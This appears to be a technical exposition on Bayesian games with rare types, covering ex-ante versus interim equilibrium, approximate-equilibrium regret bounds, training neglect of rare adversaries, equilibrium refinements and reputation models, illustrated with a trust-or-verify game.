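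With nested information, if player 1 knows everything that player 2 knows, player 2 may be unsure what player 1 believes, but player 1 is never unsure what player 2 believes. So in a game with *n* players, the first *n* levels of beliefs about beliefs determine all the others. An earlier version by Jacobovic and Solan (2024), also titled *Bayesian games with nested information*, used this fact to approximate the game by a finite one. This gave approximate equilibria but left the existence of exact equilibria open. The 2026 theorem settles that question for games with finitely many actions.

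The trust-or-verify game has nested information even if the adversary's prize varies continuously, because the counterpart knows its own prize and the agent has only one type. An interim equilibrium therefore exists. However, the theorem does not guarantee that every ex-ante δ-equilibrium is also an interim one. Jacobovic and colleagues point out that if one starts from an exact equilibrium and arbitrarily changes the actions of a sufficiently improbable set of types, the result is generally an ex-ante δ-equilibrium but not an interim one.

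### Players without a prior

The finite theorem requires each player to have a prior, though the players need not share the same one. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, study players who have beliefs at each of their types but no prior over the types themselves. The theorem's proof writes the ex-ante payoff as a weighted average of interim payoffs, and without a prior there are no weights. There is also no ex-ante stage and no way to define "almost all" types, so Kojevnikov and Song require a best reply at every type.

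In one example, each of two players has a real number as its type and believes that the other's type follows a normal distribution centred on its own. If player 1 thinks the variance is 2 and player 2 thinks it is 3, no single joint probability distribution over the two types could produce both players' beliefs.

Kojevnikov and Song supply the missing weights by choosing a probability distribution over each player's types. They then define a *surrogate game*, in which each player picks a complete plan and receives the average of its interim payoffs under those weights. The players' beliefs do not change. The only condition on the weights is that no type of any player considers an event possible if the weights give it probability zero. Their main characterisation is that a profile is a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of *every* such surrogate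 game.

A plan that is best at every type is also best on average, whatever the weights, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that some type could gain *g* by switching. Halving any permitted weights and putting the remaining half on that type gives weights that are also permitted. In the surrogate game with these new weights, the switch raises the player's payoff by at least *g*/2, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium of that game.

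In the trust-or-verify game at ε = 0, if the weights leave out the adversarial type, the adversary may wait in the resulting surrogate game. Any positive weight on that type rules out waiting, because waiting then lowers the counterpart's average payoff.

Because this game has finitely many types, a single surrogate that gives each type positive weight would be enough, as in Battigalli's construction. No distribution can give positive weight to every type in a continuum, so the characterisation uses a family of surrogates. Proving that an equilibrium exists requires only one surrogate game if the payoffs satisfy a continuity condition, which always holds with finitely many actions. One can take a Nash equilibrium of that game and correct its faults at the types the weights did not cover.

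The method requires at least one permitted set of weights. One always exists if the number of types is finite, but there may be none if two players observe the same signal from a continuum. Each player is then certain of the signal's exact value, but any single distribution assigns probability zero to almost every value. The theorem on nested information does cover some of these games, such as those in which two players know a value and a third does not.

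A shared prior can also exist for a whole game but not for any of its parts. In *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, Hellman and Levy discuss an example in which two players share a prior over all the states, but no shared prior fits their beliefs within any set of states that they commonly know they are in. They show that players in such games may be unable to agree on a bet ex ante but able to agree on one at the interim stage. The ex-ante stage, often described as a convenient fiction, affects what players do in these games.

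### Criteria other than expected payoff

If a player ranks plans by expected payoff, the terms for its other types cancel when it compares two plans that differ only at one type. This cancellation can fail under other criteria.

Tao and Xu consider players who dislike risk. A *risk measure* turns an uncertain loss into a single number, where higher is worse. At the interim stage, each type applies one risk measure to its uncertainty about the other players. Ex ante, the player applies another, the *outer* measure, to those numbers across its own types. An outer measure is *strictly monotonic* if the measured risk always rises when the loss rises at types with positive combined probability and doesn't fall at any others.

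Tao and Xu prove in Theorem 4.1 that if the outer measure is strictly monotonic, a profile is an ex-ante equilibrium exactly when it is an interim equilibrium at almost every type. Interim equilibrium implies ex-ante equilibrium under ordinary monotonicity, which means that higher losses never lower the measured risk. The converse needs strict monotonicity, since otherwise a bad choice at one type might leave the ex-ante risk unchanged. The inner measure doesn't have to be strictly monotonic, because both stages use it in the same way.

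A small example shows how a player can overlook a bad choice. An agent does routine jobs 90% of the time and hard jobs 10% of the time. It knows which kind of job it has, so the kind of job is its type. On a hard job, the agent loses 10 whatever it does. On a routine job, it loses 1 if it is careful and 3 if it is careless.

| Measure over the agent's own types | Careful on routine jobs | Careless on routine jobs |
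|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Worst case | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 50% | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Entropic measure | 7.699 | 7.706 |

Under a worst-case criterion, carelessness on routine jobs makes no difference, although nine-tenths of all jobs are routine. It also makes no difference to the average over the worst 10%, called conditional value-at-risk, because those are all hard jobs. In this example, it does affect the average over the worst half, which includes some routine jobs.

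The entropic measure in the last row is the logarithm of the expected value of *e* raised to the power of the loss. It is strictly monotonic, so the theorem applies and the careful plan scores better, but only by 0.007, compared with a difference of 1.8 in expected loss. Strict monotonicity ensures that a mistake worsens the score, even if only slightly, which is enough for exact equilibrium but may not be enough for an approximate one.

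A player can overlook common types in this way as well as rare ones. Expected payoff gives little weight to rare types, but a worst-case criterion gives no weight to any type that does better than the worst-off type, however common it is. In the trust-or-verify game, suppose that the cooperative type has a payoff of 0 and that the counterpart ranks its plans by the worst payoff of any of its types. If the agent trusts, the adversarial type gets 5 from attacking and 0 from waiting, but the worst payoff across the two types is 0 either way. Waiting is therefore acceptable ex ante even if half of all counterparts are adversarial.

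### Several possible priors

In Tao and Xu's model, players measure the uncertainty about their own type separately from the uncertainty about other players' types. If a player instead evaluates both together, its choice at one type can depend on what happens at its other types. Tao and Xu describe a 2026 model by Liu in which players do this. Ex-ante and interim equilibrium still coincide in that model under suitable conditions, but only because the player revises its measure of risk after learning its type, and the revision can differ from type to type.

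The clearest example is a player who is unsure which prior is correct. Under the *maxmin* rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, such a player finds each plan's lowest expected payoff across a set of priors and chooses the plan for which it is highest.

Suppose an agent serves new and old customers and has to guess whether each one is cooperative or adversarial. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Old customers are always cooperative, so the agent guesses right about them. It knows that one-third of all encounters are with new, cooperative customers. The other two-thirds are with new adversaries or old customers, but it doesn't know in what proportion. Let *q* be the probability of meeting a new adversary, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. (The numbers are those of Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn with balls of three colours.)

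If the agent plans to guess "cooperative" for new customers, it is right with probability 1 − *q*, which could be as low as 1/3. If it plans to guess "adversarial", it is right about new adversaries and old customers, who together always have probability 2/3. So ex ante it prefers "adversarial".

Now a new customer arrives. The probability that this customer is adversarial is *q*/(*q* + 1/3), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, guessing "adversarial" is never right and guessing "cooperative" is right a third of the time, so the agent abandons its plan and guesses "cooperative".

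The old customers cause the reversal. Ex ante, guessing "adversarial" protects the agent against uncertainty about how many customers are old, because the guess is right about both groups whose sizes are uncertain. This protection no longer helps once the agent knows it has a new customer. The payoff from old customers no longer cancels, because changing the guess for new customers changes which prior is worst. The equivalence fails in both directions, since the best interim choice is not part of the best ex-ante plan.

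In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that consistency is restored if the set of priors is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of the possible probabilities of the player's own types with the possible beliefs at each type. In the example, the probability of meeting a new customer ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability that a new customer is adversarial ranges from 0 to 2/3. A rectangular set would allow every combination of these probabilities, but in the original set a higher probability of meeting a new customer always comes with a higher probability that the customer is adversarial.

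With the rectangular set, a plan to guess "adversarial" could be wrong every time, since all customers might be new and cooperative. Guessing "cooperative" is still right at least a third of the time, so the agent prefers it both ex ante and at the interim stage. But the enlarged set that makes these preferences consistent includes priors that contradict the agent's knowledge that new, cooperative customers made up exactly one-third of all encounters.

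Rectangularity does not prevent the problem with worst cases either. In the enlarged set, the worst prior for the plan of guessing "cooperative" gives old customers probability zero. If the agent made a mistake that cut its payoff from old customers from 1 to 1/2, its worst-case payoff would still be 1/3. To rule this out, every prior in the set must also give each type positive probability.

### Policies that cannot vary by type

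The proof also assumes that a player can change its action at one type without changing the rest of its plan. A contract signed before the lottery removes this freedom, and so does a rule that an organisation applies to all its staff. An agent may then choose the available plan with the highest expected payoff and still act very badly at one type, even though every type is possible.

The equivalence fails in a version of the trust-or-verify game where the agent has two types. With probability 0.002, the agent is handling payments, where it meets an adversary with probability 0.4. On all other jobs, that probability is about 0.0002. The overall probability of meeting an adversary is still ε = 0.001. The agent knows which kind of job it has, but the adversary does not.

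Suppose the adversary attacks. On payments, the agent expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 500 = −194 from trusting and 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5 from verifying. On other jobs it does better by trusting.

| Policy | Payoff on payments | Payoff on other jobs | Ex-ante payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everywhere | −194 | 9.90 | 9.490 |
| Verify everywhere | 5 | 9.00 | 8.990 |
| Verify only on payments | 5 | 9.90 | 9.888 |

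An agent that can choose freely at each type verifies only on payments. The adversary is still willing to attack. Given that an adversary is present, the agent is handling payments with probability 0.0008/0.001 = 0.8, so an attack earns 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average, which is better than waiting. This profile is therefore both an ex-ante and an interim equilibrium. (If the adversary could see the job, it would not attack payments that the agent always verified. In equilibrium the agent would then verify payments five times out of six, and an adversary would attack them once in 200 encounters.)

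An agent that must act the same way on every job can only compare the first two rows, so it trusts everywhere. The adversary attacks, and neither side can do better with the plans available to it. Yet the interim regret on payments is 5 − (−194) = 199. Because payments are rare, this lowers the agent's ex-ante payoff by only 0.002 × 199 = 0.398, from 9.888 to 9.490. No uniform policy is optimal for both of the agent's types, since one does better by verifying and the other by trusting.

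A uniform policy switches to verifying only when the overall probability of an adversary exceeds 1/500. If adversaries stay as common on each kind of job as they are now, payments would have to rise to about 0.45% of all jobs, up from 0.2%, to reach that threshold. If payments stay at 0.2%, the policy would switch only if more than about nine in ten counterparts on payments were adversaries.

Restricting players to continuous plans does not have this effect, because a player can still change a continuous plan over a small range of types and leave it almost unchanged elsewhere. Whether a restriction has this effect depends on how far a change at one type requires changes at others.

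Neural networks may face a partial restriction of this kind, though this is an inference from the example, not an experimental result. A network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute its actions in every situation, so training it to verify on payments may make it verify more often on other jobs too. A sufficiently large network that can recognise payments can represent the free policy, so any restriction would come from how training changes the network. If the network could not recognise payments, its type would not include the kind of job, and trusting everywhere would be its best reply at the interim stage as well.

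Suppose the adversary always attacks, and each extra percentage point of verification on payments spreads to other jobs, adding *k* percentage points there. Always verifying payments raises the ex-ante payoff by 0.398, and always verifying other jobs lowers it by 0.898. More verification therefore raises the average payoff only if 0.398 is greater than 0.898 × *k*, so *k* must be below about 0.44. If *k* is higher, training on the average payoff would push the agent towards trusting everywhere, and its regret on payments would stay at 199.

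## How tightly does ex-ante equilibrium bind a rare type?

An approximate ex-ante equilibrium binds a rare type only loosely. If no player can raise its ex-ante payoff by more than δ, a type of probability *p* may still be giving up as much as δ/*p*. The theorem on exact equilibrium does not show this because its δ is zero, which makes δ/*p* zero for any positive *p*. Computers usually find approximate equilibria, so the size of δ matters there.

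### The bound

Let *r(tᵢ)* be the interim regret of type *tᵢ*, which is what it could gain by switching to its best action while the other players keep their plans. A player that can choose separately at each type gains most ex ante by making all these switches at once. Its largest possible ex-ante gain is therefore

Σ *p(tᵢ)* · *r(tᵢ)*, summed over its own types.

In an ex-ante δ-equilibrium this sum is at most δ. No term is negative, so each term is also at most δ. Dividing by the type's probability gives *r(tᵢ)* ≤ δ/*p(tᵢ)*.

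The trust-or-verify game shows that no smaller bound would be correct. Let ε be 0.002, and suppose the agent trusts and the adversarial type waits. That type's regret is 5, so its player could gain 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 ex ante, and the agent could gain nothing. The profile is therefore an ex-ante δ-equilibrium with δ = 0.01, and the type's regret equals the bound, δ/ε = 0.01/0.002 = 5.

An interim δ-equilibrium is also an ex-ante δ-equilibrium, because if no type can gain more than δ by deviating, the average gain cannot exceed δ. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, therefore treat the ex-ante guarantee as the weaker one. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) points out that a positive result, such as a proof that an algorithm finds an equilibrium, is stronger if it holds at the interim stage.

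The table shows how much regret a tolerance of 0.01 allows and how small the tolerance would have to be to keep regret below 0.1.

| Probability of the type | Largest regret if δ = 0.01 | δ needed to keep regret at or below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 |

All of a player's types share the same δ, so they cannot all reach their own limit at once. Splitting a rare type into rarer ones that act the same way does not change the player's expected loss. A hundred adversarial types with probability 0.00001 each could all wait, and their player would lose 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 in expectation, the same as with one adversarial type of probability 0.001.

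The adversarial type can lose at most 5 by playing badly, so with δ = 0.01 any ε of 0.002 or less leaves it free to do anything.

### A solver that finds a harmless adversary

Suppose someone runs an equilibrium solver on the trust-or-verify game with ε = 0.001 and sets it to stop when no player can gain more than 0.01 ex ante. The solver will stop if it reaches the profile in which the agent trusts and the adversarial type waits. Waiting lowers the adversarial type's payoff by 5, but it lowers the counterpart's average payoff by only 0.005, which is below the 0.01 threshold.

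The agent's conditional score against the adversarial type is its average payoff in episodes where that type is present. This score is 10 in the solver's profile, the same as against a cooperative counterpart. In the exact equilibrium, the adversary attacks and the score is −500.

Every profile in which the agent trusts passes the solver's test at this ε. If the adversary attacks with probability *a*, the agent's conditional score is 10 − 510*a*, which ranges from 10 to −500, while its overall score ranges only from 10 to 9.49. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the conditional score from the solver's output, even though the overall score is roughly right.

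The approximation is still off by 0.51, about fifty times the tolerance. The tolerance limits how much a player could gain by changing its own plan, but not how much that change would affect other players. An attack that raises the adversary's payoff by 5 lowers the agent's by 510.

With a looser tolerance, the mistake can also affect what the agent should do. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the solver would again accept the profile in which the agent trusts and the adversary waits. If the agent relied on that profile but adversaries always attacked, it would earn 4.9 on average by trusting, compared with 8.9 by verifying.

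The units of δ matter as well. Pieroth and Sandholm assume that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Dividing every payoff in the trust-or-verify game by 500 would bring them into this range, but the adversary's gain of 5 would become 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, waiting would then pass the ex-ante test even if every counterpart were adversarial, and it would pass the interim test too. Rescaling each player's payoffs separately leaves the exact equilibria unchanged, so it is safer to set the tolerance in units scaled to the adversary's own stakes.

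### Why training neglects rare types

Learning algorithms have the same problem when they draw types from the prior. Many improve a policy by computing a *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise the average payoff fastest. If the adversarial type has its own parameters, they affect only that type's term in the ex-ante payoff, and ε multiplies that term. The gradient for those parameters is therefore ε times what it would be if the type were always present.

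The formula that Li and colleagues derive for teams with a possible traitor shows where this factor comes from. It multiplies the adversary's gradient by the agent's type, which is 0 in an episode without an adversary, so the adversary learns nothing from those episodes. At ε = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains one adversary on average, and 37% of batches contain none.

A small calculation shows how much this slows learning. Suppose the agent always trusts, the adversarial type starts by attacking half the time, and the algorithm adjusts the log-odds of attacking by exact gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1. If the adversary were present in every episode, it would attack 99% of the time after about 215 updates. At ε = 0.001, this takes about 216,000 updates, and after the first 215 the adversary attacks only 51% of the time. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01 would not even start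 training, because the counterpart initially gains only 0.0025 ex ante by attacking more.

More training does not always help. Many training methods add a penalty that keeps parameters small, and the penalty does not shrink when the type becomes rarer. In the same example, with a penalty of 0.0005 times the square of the log-odds, an adversary that is always present ends up attacking 99.9% of the time. One present with probability 0.001 settles at 73%, however long training lasts. The rare adversary's regret is about 1.35.

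Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size, which can offset part of the effect if the rare type has its own parameters. If the rare type shares a network with common types, the common types' gradients dominate the shared parameters.

### Testing every type

The obvious remedy is to require every type to be within δ of its best payoff. Waiting then fails in the trust-or-verify game, even at ε = 0, because the adversarial type's regret is 5 whatever its probability.

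Research on auctions uses both standards. A bidder's type is usually its *valuation*, what the goods are worth to it. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) requires the loss to be small at every possible valuation, while *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) looks for ex-ante equilibria. An exact ex-ante equilibrium can fail the interim condition only at types with combined probability zero, but an approximate one can fail it at types with positive combined probability.

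Testing every type takes more computation. When valuations and bids are continuous, a program can try only some of them. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (2023) estimates the worst loss at any type by trying an evenly spaced grid of alternative bids and averaging the payoffs over sampled cases.

A grid can miss a large gain because, in an auction, raising a bid from just below the highest rival bid to just above it turns a loss into a win. Pieroth and Sandholm limit this error by showing that, under certain conditions, few of these jumps fall close together. One condition is that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as the bidder's type changes, which excludes a bidder that makes the same bid over a range of valuations.

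Correlated types make the test even harder. If types are independent, every type of a bidder expects the same distribution of rival bids, so each sample helps evaluate all types. If types are correlated, the expected distribution depends on the bidder's own type, and with a continuum of types no exact type is likely to appear twice in the data. Pieroth and Sandholm group similar types, but for correlated types they offer only an ex-ante guarantee. A group of rare types has few samples, and its error can be large even when the average error is small.

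A less demanding remedy is Battigalli's reweighting, which changes a type's weight in its own player's payoff without changing anyone's beliefs. This weight is the *p* in δ/*p*, so if the solver raises it to one half for the adversarial type, a tolerance of 0.01 limits that type's regret to 0.02. This works well for a few types, but if a thousand types have equal weight, each can again have a regret of up to 10.

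Even a strict test of every type does not limit the harm to the agent. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* warns that a strategy with a negligible loss can be arbitrarily far from equilibrium. If a successful attack earned the adversary only 0.005, waiting would pass the interim test with δ = 0.01, but the agent would still lose 510 if the adversary attacked instead.

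### Training each type as a separate player

Another remedy is to train the adversarial type as a separate player with its own policy. Li and colleagues do this, so the adversary does not have to share parameters with the cooperative agents.

An adversary with its own parameters still has a gradient scaled by ε if it learns from episodes drawn from the prior and counts a payoff of zero whenever it is absent. To remove this factor, training has to use only episodes in which the adversary is present, or give those episodes more weight. Li and colleagues assume that one agent is vulnerable to attack in each episode, so their adversary is not rare in this sense. Training only on episodes in which the adversary is present also works for a type of probability zero, provided its beliefs are specified.

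The adversary also has to keep up with the agent, so Li and colleagues update the adversary's policy faster than the team's. It has then almost finished adapting before the team changes much. This takes extra computation for an event that may almost never happen. Their convergence proof relies on assumptions from stochastic approximation theory, and they describe a general guarantee for a finite number of samples as an open problem.

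To test a finished team, Li and colleagues fix its policy and train a new adversary against it, repeating this for each team member. An attack found this way proves that the adversary can gain at least that much, but a failed attack proves much less because the training may have missed a better one. Timbers and colleagues use reinforcement learning to search for profitable deviations. Pieroth and Sandholm likewise point out that this method gives a lower bound on regret, so it cannot certify that a profile is an approximate equilibrium.

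### Equilibria that allow for mistakes

Game theory's stricter forms of equilibrium were developed mainly for *unreached moves*, which nobody gets to make if all players follow their plans, so they may not solve the problem here. In Battigalli's example, player 2 could deter player 1 by planning a reply that would hurt them both, because player 2 never had to carry it out. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) describes the stricter forms as ways to formalise backward induction, the idea that rational players pursue their future goals whatever has happened before.

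Reinhard Selten published the best-known version in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. His earlier definition ruled out irrational plans in unreached parts of the game only when those parts formed complete games of their own. The new definition first converts the game to its *agent form*, in which a separate agent makes each decision but receives the payoff of the player it acts for. It then requires every agent to take every available action with at least a small minimum probability, as if its hand might tremble. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of these constrained games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

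In Battigalli's example, player 1 would now sometimes pass the move to player 2 by mistake. Since player 2 would then move with positive probability, planning the harmful reply would lower its expected payoff, so it would have to plan the better one. Selten proved that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that the agent form can allow *weakly dominated* strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A player may avoid a good plan because it expects to tremble at a later move. This cannot happen in the trust-or-verify game, where each type moves only once.

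Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, from *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), also requires worse mistakes to be much less likely than milder ones. If one strategy earns less than another, its probability can be at most a small fraction η of the other's, and η then shrinks to zero. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so an ex-ante loss of 0.005 counts as a mistake just as a loss of 5 would. The drawback is having to rank all of a player's complete plans, and a player with ten types and two actions has 1,024 of them.

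*Sequential equilibrium* specifies beliefs as well as strategies. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given what the player believes has happened so far. At unreached decisions, these beliefs must be limits of the beliefs Bayes' rule would give if every action had a small positive probability. Using this concept requires finding and checking a belief for every decision in the game.

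The requirements differ in what they cover.

| Requirement | Type of probability zero | Unreached move |
|---|---|---|
| Test every type's regret | covered, given its beliefs | not covered |
| Train each type separately | covered, given its beliefs and enough episodes with it | not covered |
| Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium | not covered | covered |
| Proper equilibrium | not covered | covered |
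| Sequential equilibrium | outside the standard definition | covered |

When ε = 0, trembles affect the players' actions but not the type lottery, so the adversarial type still has probability zero. In the agent form, attacking and waiting therefore give the adversary's agent the same ex-ante payoff, and waiting can be part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Proper equilibrium does not rank the two plans either, because their payoffs are equal.

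At ε = 0.001, the three concepts rule out waiting against an agent that trusts, but so does exact Nash equilibrium. They fix the solver's problem only if the solver also measures gains at the interim stage. An approximate version of trembling-hand perfection that measured gains ex ante would still allow a regret of δ/*p*.

### Letting the lottery make mistakes

Myerson and Reny (2017) point out in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* that Kreps and Wilson defined sequential equilibrium for finite games in which every state chosen by nature (the lottery in Harsanyi's model) has positive probability. Myerson and Reny extend the definition to infinite games, where most states usually have probability zero. To test what players would do in such states, they slightly change both nature's probabilities and the players' strategies.

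In Myerson and Reny (2020), after any event that has positive probability, a player must be within the tolerance of the best it can then achieve. Because the tolerance is conditional on the event, a mistake counts in full even if the event is unlikely. The 2017 draft exempted a set of signals that were unlikely whatever the players did, which might have let a sufficiently rare type play badly, but the published definition has no such exemption.

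Changing nature's probabilities also affects how players explain unexpected events. In one of Myerson and Reny's examples, a player sees a number that either nature or another player has chosen. Nature draws from a continuum, so any particular number has probability zero. If only players could make mistakes, someone who saw a number that a mistake could produce would always conclude that the other player had chosen it. Similarly, an agent at ε = 0 that saw an attack would have to conclude that a cooperative counterpart had made a mistake. If nature can err too, the attacker may instead be an adversarial type that was assigned probability zero, and the relative sizes of the two errors determine which explanation the agent believes.

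*A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) notes that related definitions model only the players' mistakes, except for Myerson and Reny's, which also changes nature's probabilities. Because these changes can be arbitrary, they leave a lot of freedom in what players believe after an event of probability zero. Some of the resulting equilibria look unreasonable, as Myerson and Reny acknowledge. One restriction they suggest is that if nature draws two things independently, they should stay independent when its probabilities change.

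This restriction would determine what the adversary does in the earlier example where half of all agents are careful but the prior doesn't specify what an adversarial type of probability zero believes about them. If nature draws the two players' types independently, and beliefs must respect that independence even for a type of probability zero, the adversary must assign probability one half to facing a careful agent, so it attacks.

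## Can a very rare type change how everyone else plays?

A type that almost never occurs can change how everyone else plays if meeting it would be very harmful, if other types can gain from imitating it over many rounds, or if players are unsure what others believe about it. In a game with fixed payoffs and finitely many types and moves, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without the rare type as that type's probability ε goes to zero. The effect can persist if the stakes, the number of rounds or the chain of beliefs grows while ε shrinks.

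### High stakes

If the adversarial type attacks with probability *a* in the trust-or-verify game, the chance of an attack in any one encounter is ε*a*. The agent earns 10 − 510ε*a* on average by trusting and 9 − 10ε*a* by verifying, so it prefers to trust when ε*a* is below 1/500, or 0.002. The adversary prefers to attack when the agent trusts with probability above 1/6.

If ε is below 0.002, the agent trusts even if every adversary attacks, so every adversary attacks. If ε is above 0.002, neither side can settle on a single action. An agent that always trusted would face so many attacks that it would rather verify, but one that always verified would face none and would rather trust. In the only equilibrium, the agent trusts with probability 1/6, which makes the adversary indifferent, and the adversary attacks with probability 0.002/ε, which makes the agent indifferent. (At exactly 0.002,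 the adversary always attacks and the agent can trust with any probability from 1/6 to 1.)

| ε | Agent trusts | Adversary attacks | Attacks per 100,000 encounters | Successful attacks per 100,000 | Agent's average payoff | Agent's conditional score against adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | always | always | 10 | 10 | 9.95 | −500 |
| 0.001 | always | always | 100 | 100 | 9.49 | −500 |
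| 0.01 | 1 time in 6 | 1 time in 5 | 200 | 33 | 8.98 | −9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 time in 6 | 1 time in 50 | 200 | 33 | 8.98 | 7.3 |

Above the threshold, the overall attack rate stays at 0.002 because each adversary attacks less often as adversaries become more common. Below the threshold, the agent doesn't guard against attacks at all. There are three times as many successful attacks at ε = 0.001 as at ε = 0.1, although adversaries are a hundred times rarer.

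At ε = 0.001, trusting is optimal for the agent both ex ante and at the interim stage. No type of either player can raise its expected payoff by deviating, but the agent loses 500 whenever it meets an adversary. Both equilibrium concepts allow a large loss if it is rare enough, so neither protects the agent.

The agent would behave differently if an attack did more damage. Suppose verifying lowers the agent's payoff by *c* when there is no attack and raises it by *L* when there is one. The agent then verifies once the chance of an attack exceeds *c*/(*c* + *L*). At ε = 0.001, this happens if a successful attack lowers the agent's payoff by more than 1,000, rather than by 500. An adversary ten times rarer has the same effect if it does about ten times as much damage.

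### Reputation

A rare type can also matter because others pretend to be it. The standard example is Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a monopolist owns a shop in each of many towns and faces a different potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter, and each sees what happened in earlier towns.

An entrant gets 0 by staying out, *b* if it enters and the monopolist acquiesces, and *b* − 1 if the monopolist fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The monopolist gets *a* > 1 if the entrant stays out, 0 if it acquiesces and −1 if it fights.

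Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the monopolist cannot scare off later entrants by fighting the first few, although that strategy seems sensible. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the monopolist acquiesces and the competitor enters. Fighting in the second-last town therefore cannot affect the last one, so the monopolist acquiesces there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters.

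Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability that the monopolist is tough, meaning that it gets 0 from fighting and −1 from acquiescing. Only the monopolist knows whether it is tough. The prior probability of the tough type is ε, and *p* is the probability an entrant assigns to that type after seeing what happened in earlier towns.

In their equilibrium, an entrant with *n* towns left, including its own, stays out if *p* > *bⁿ* and enters if *p* < *bⁿ*. Suppose *b* = 1/2 and ε = 0.001. Since (1/2)¹⁰ is about 0.00098 and (1/2)⁹ is about 0.00195, entrants stay out until only nine towns remain. With 20 towns, they stay out of the first 11, and with 1,000 towns, they stay out of the first 991. If the probability of a tough type were one in a million, entrants would still stay out of all but the last 19 towns.

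If more than ten towns remain, even an ordinary monopolist would fight any entrant, because acquiescing would reveal that it is not tough and every later entrant would then enter. With nine towns left, the entrant expects a fight with a probability of only about 0.26, so it enters, and an ordinary monopolist usually acquiesces. If the monopolist fights, *p* rises to 1/256, and the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out.

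Few fights are needed because each one multiplies the monopolist's reputation, *p*, by at least a fixed factor. With *b* = 1/2, an entrant enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. A tough monopolist always fights, so by Bayes' rule a fight at least doubles *p*. If *p* starts at 0.001, it passes one half within nine fights, and nobody enters after that. The number of fights needed therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

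Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also find that fighting early entrants can be rational because it deters later ones. According to Kreps and Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts's models allow a continuum of monopolist types, so the result does not seem to depend on having only two.

The effect depends on the monopolist's patience. Fighting costs an ordinary monopolist 1 now and can earn it at most *a* in each later town. If its discount factor from one town to the next is below 1/(*a* + 1), even deterring every later entrant is not worth one fight. Kreps and Wilson show that it then acquiesces to the first entrant.

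The tough monopolist is a payoff type, so in some equilibria it does not always fight. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two towns, *b* = 1/2 and a 2/3 probability that the monopolist is tough. Both types acquiesce to the first entrant, because the second entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. Kreps and Wilson rule out this equilibrium by requiring that fighting never make the monopolist seem less likely to be tough.

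A behavioural type that always fights makes this extra condition unnecessary. Suppose there are infinitely many towns, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1/2, and the monopolist discounts each successive town by a factor of 0.99. An ordinary monopolist could choose always to fight, and would then face at most nine entries. Even if these all came first, its average discounted payoff would be at least 1.74, so it must earn at least that much in every Nash equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.999, this lower bound rises to 1.97.

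In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general lower bound on the payoff of a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. If one of the player's possible types is committed to the action the player would most like to be known for, a patient enough player is guaranteed almost the payoff that a known commitment to that action would bring.

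Rare types can also support cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both know how many rounds they will play, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. In 1982, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson studied what happens if one player may, with probability ε, be a type that plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. They showed that the maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. An ordinary player gains by imitating the cooperative type until near the end, much as a hostile type may build trust before betraying it.

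If both sides may be tough, the outcome depends on how likely each is to be tough. Kreps and Wilson study a monopolist that faces the same entrant repeatedly, where a tough entrant prefers to enter even if the monopolist fights. In the continuous-time version, with *a* = 2, *b* = 1/2 and a monopolist that is tough with probability 0.001, the advantage shifts to the entrant when its own probability of being tough passes about 0.032. If that probability is 0.01, an ordinary entrant will probably back down at once, and an ordinary monopolist expects 68% of what it would earn without entry. If it is 0.1, an ordinary monopolist expects to earn nothing.

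### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

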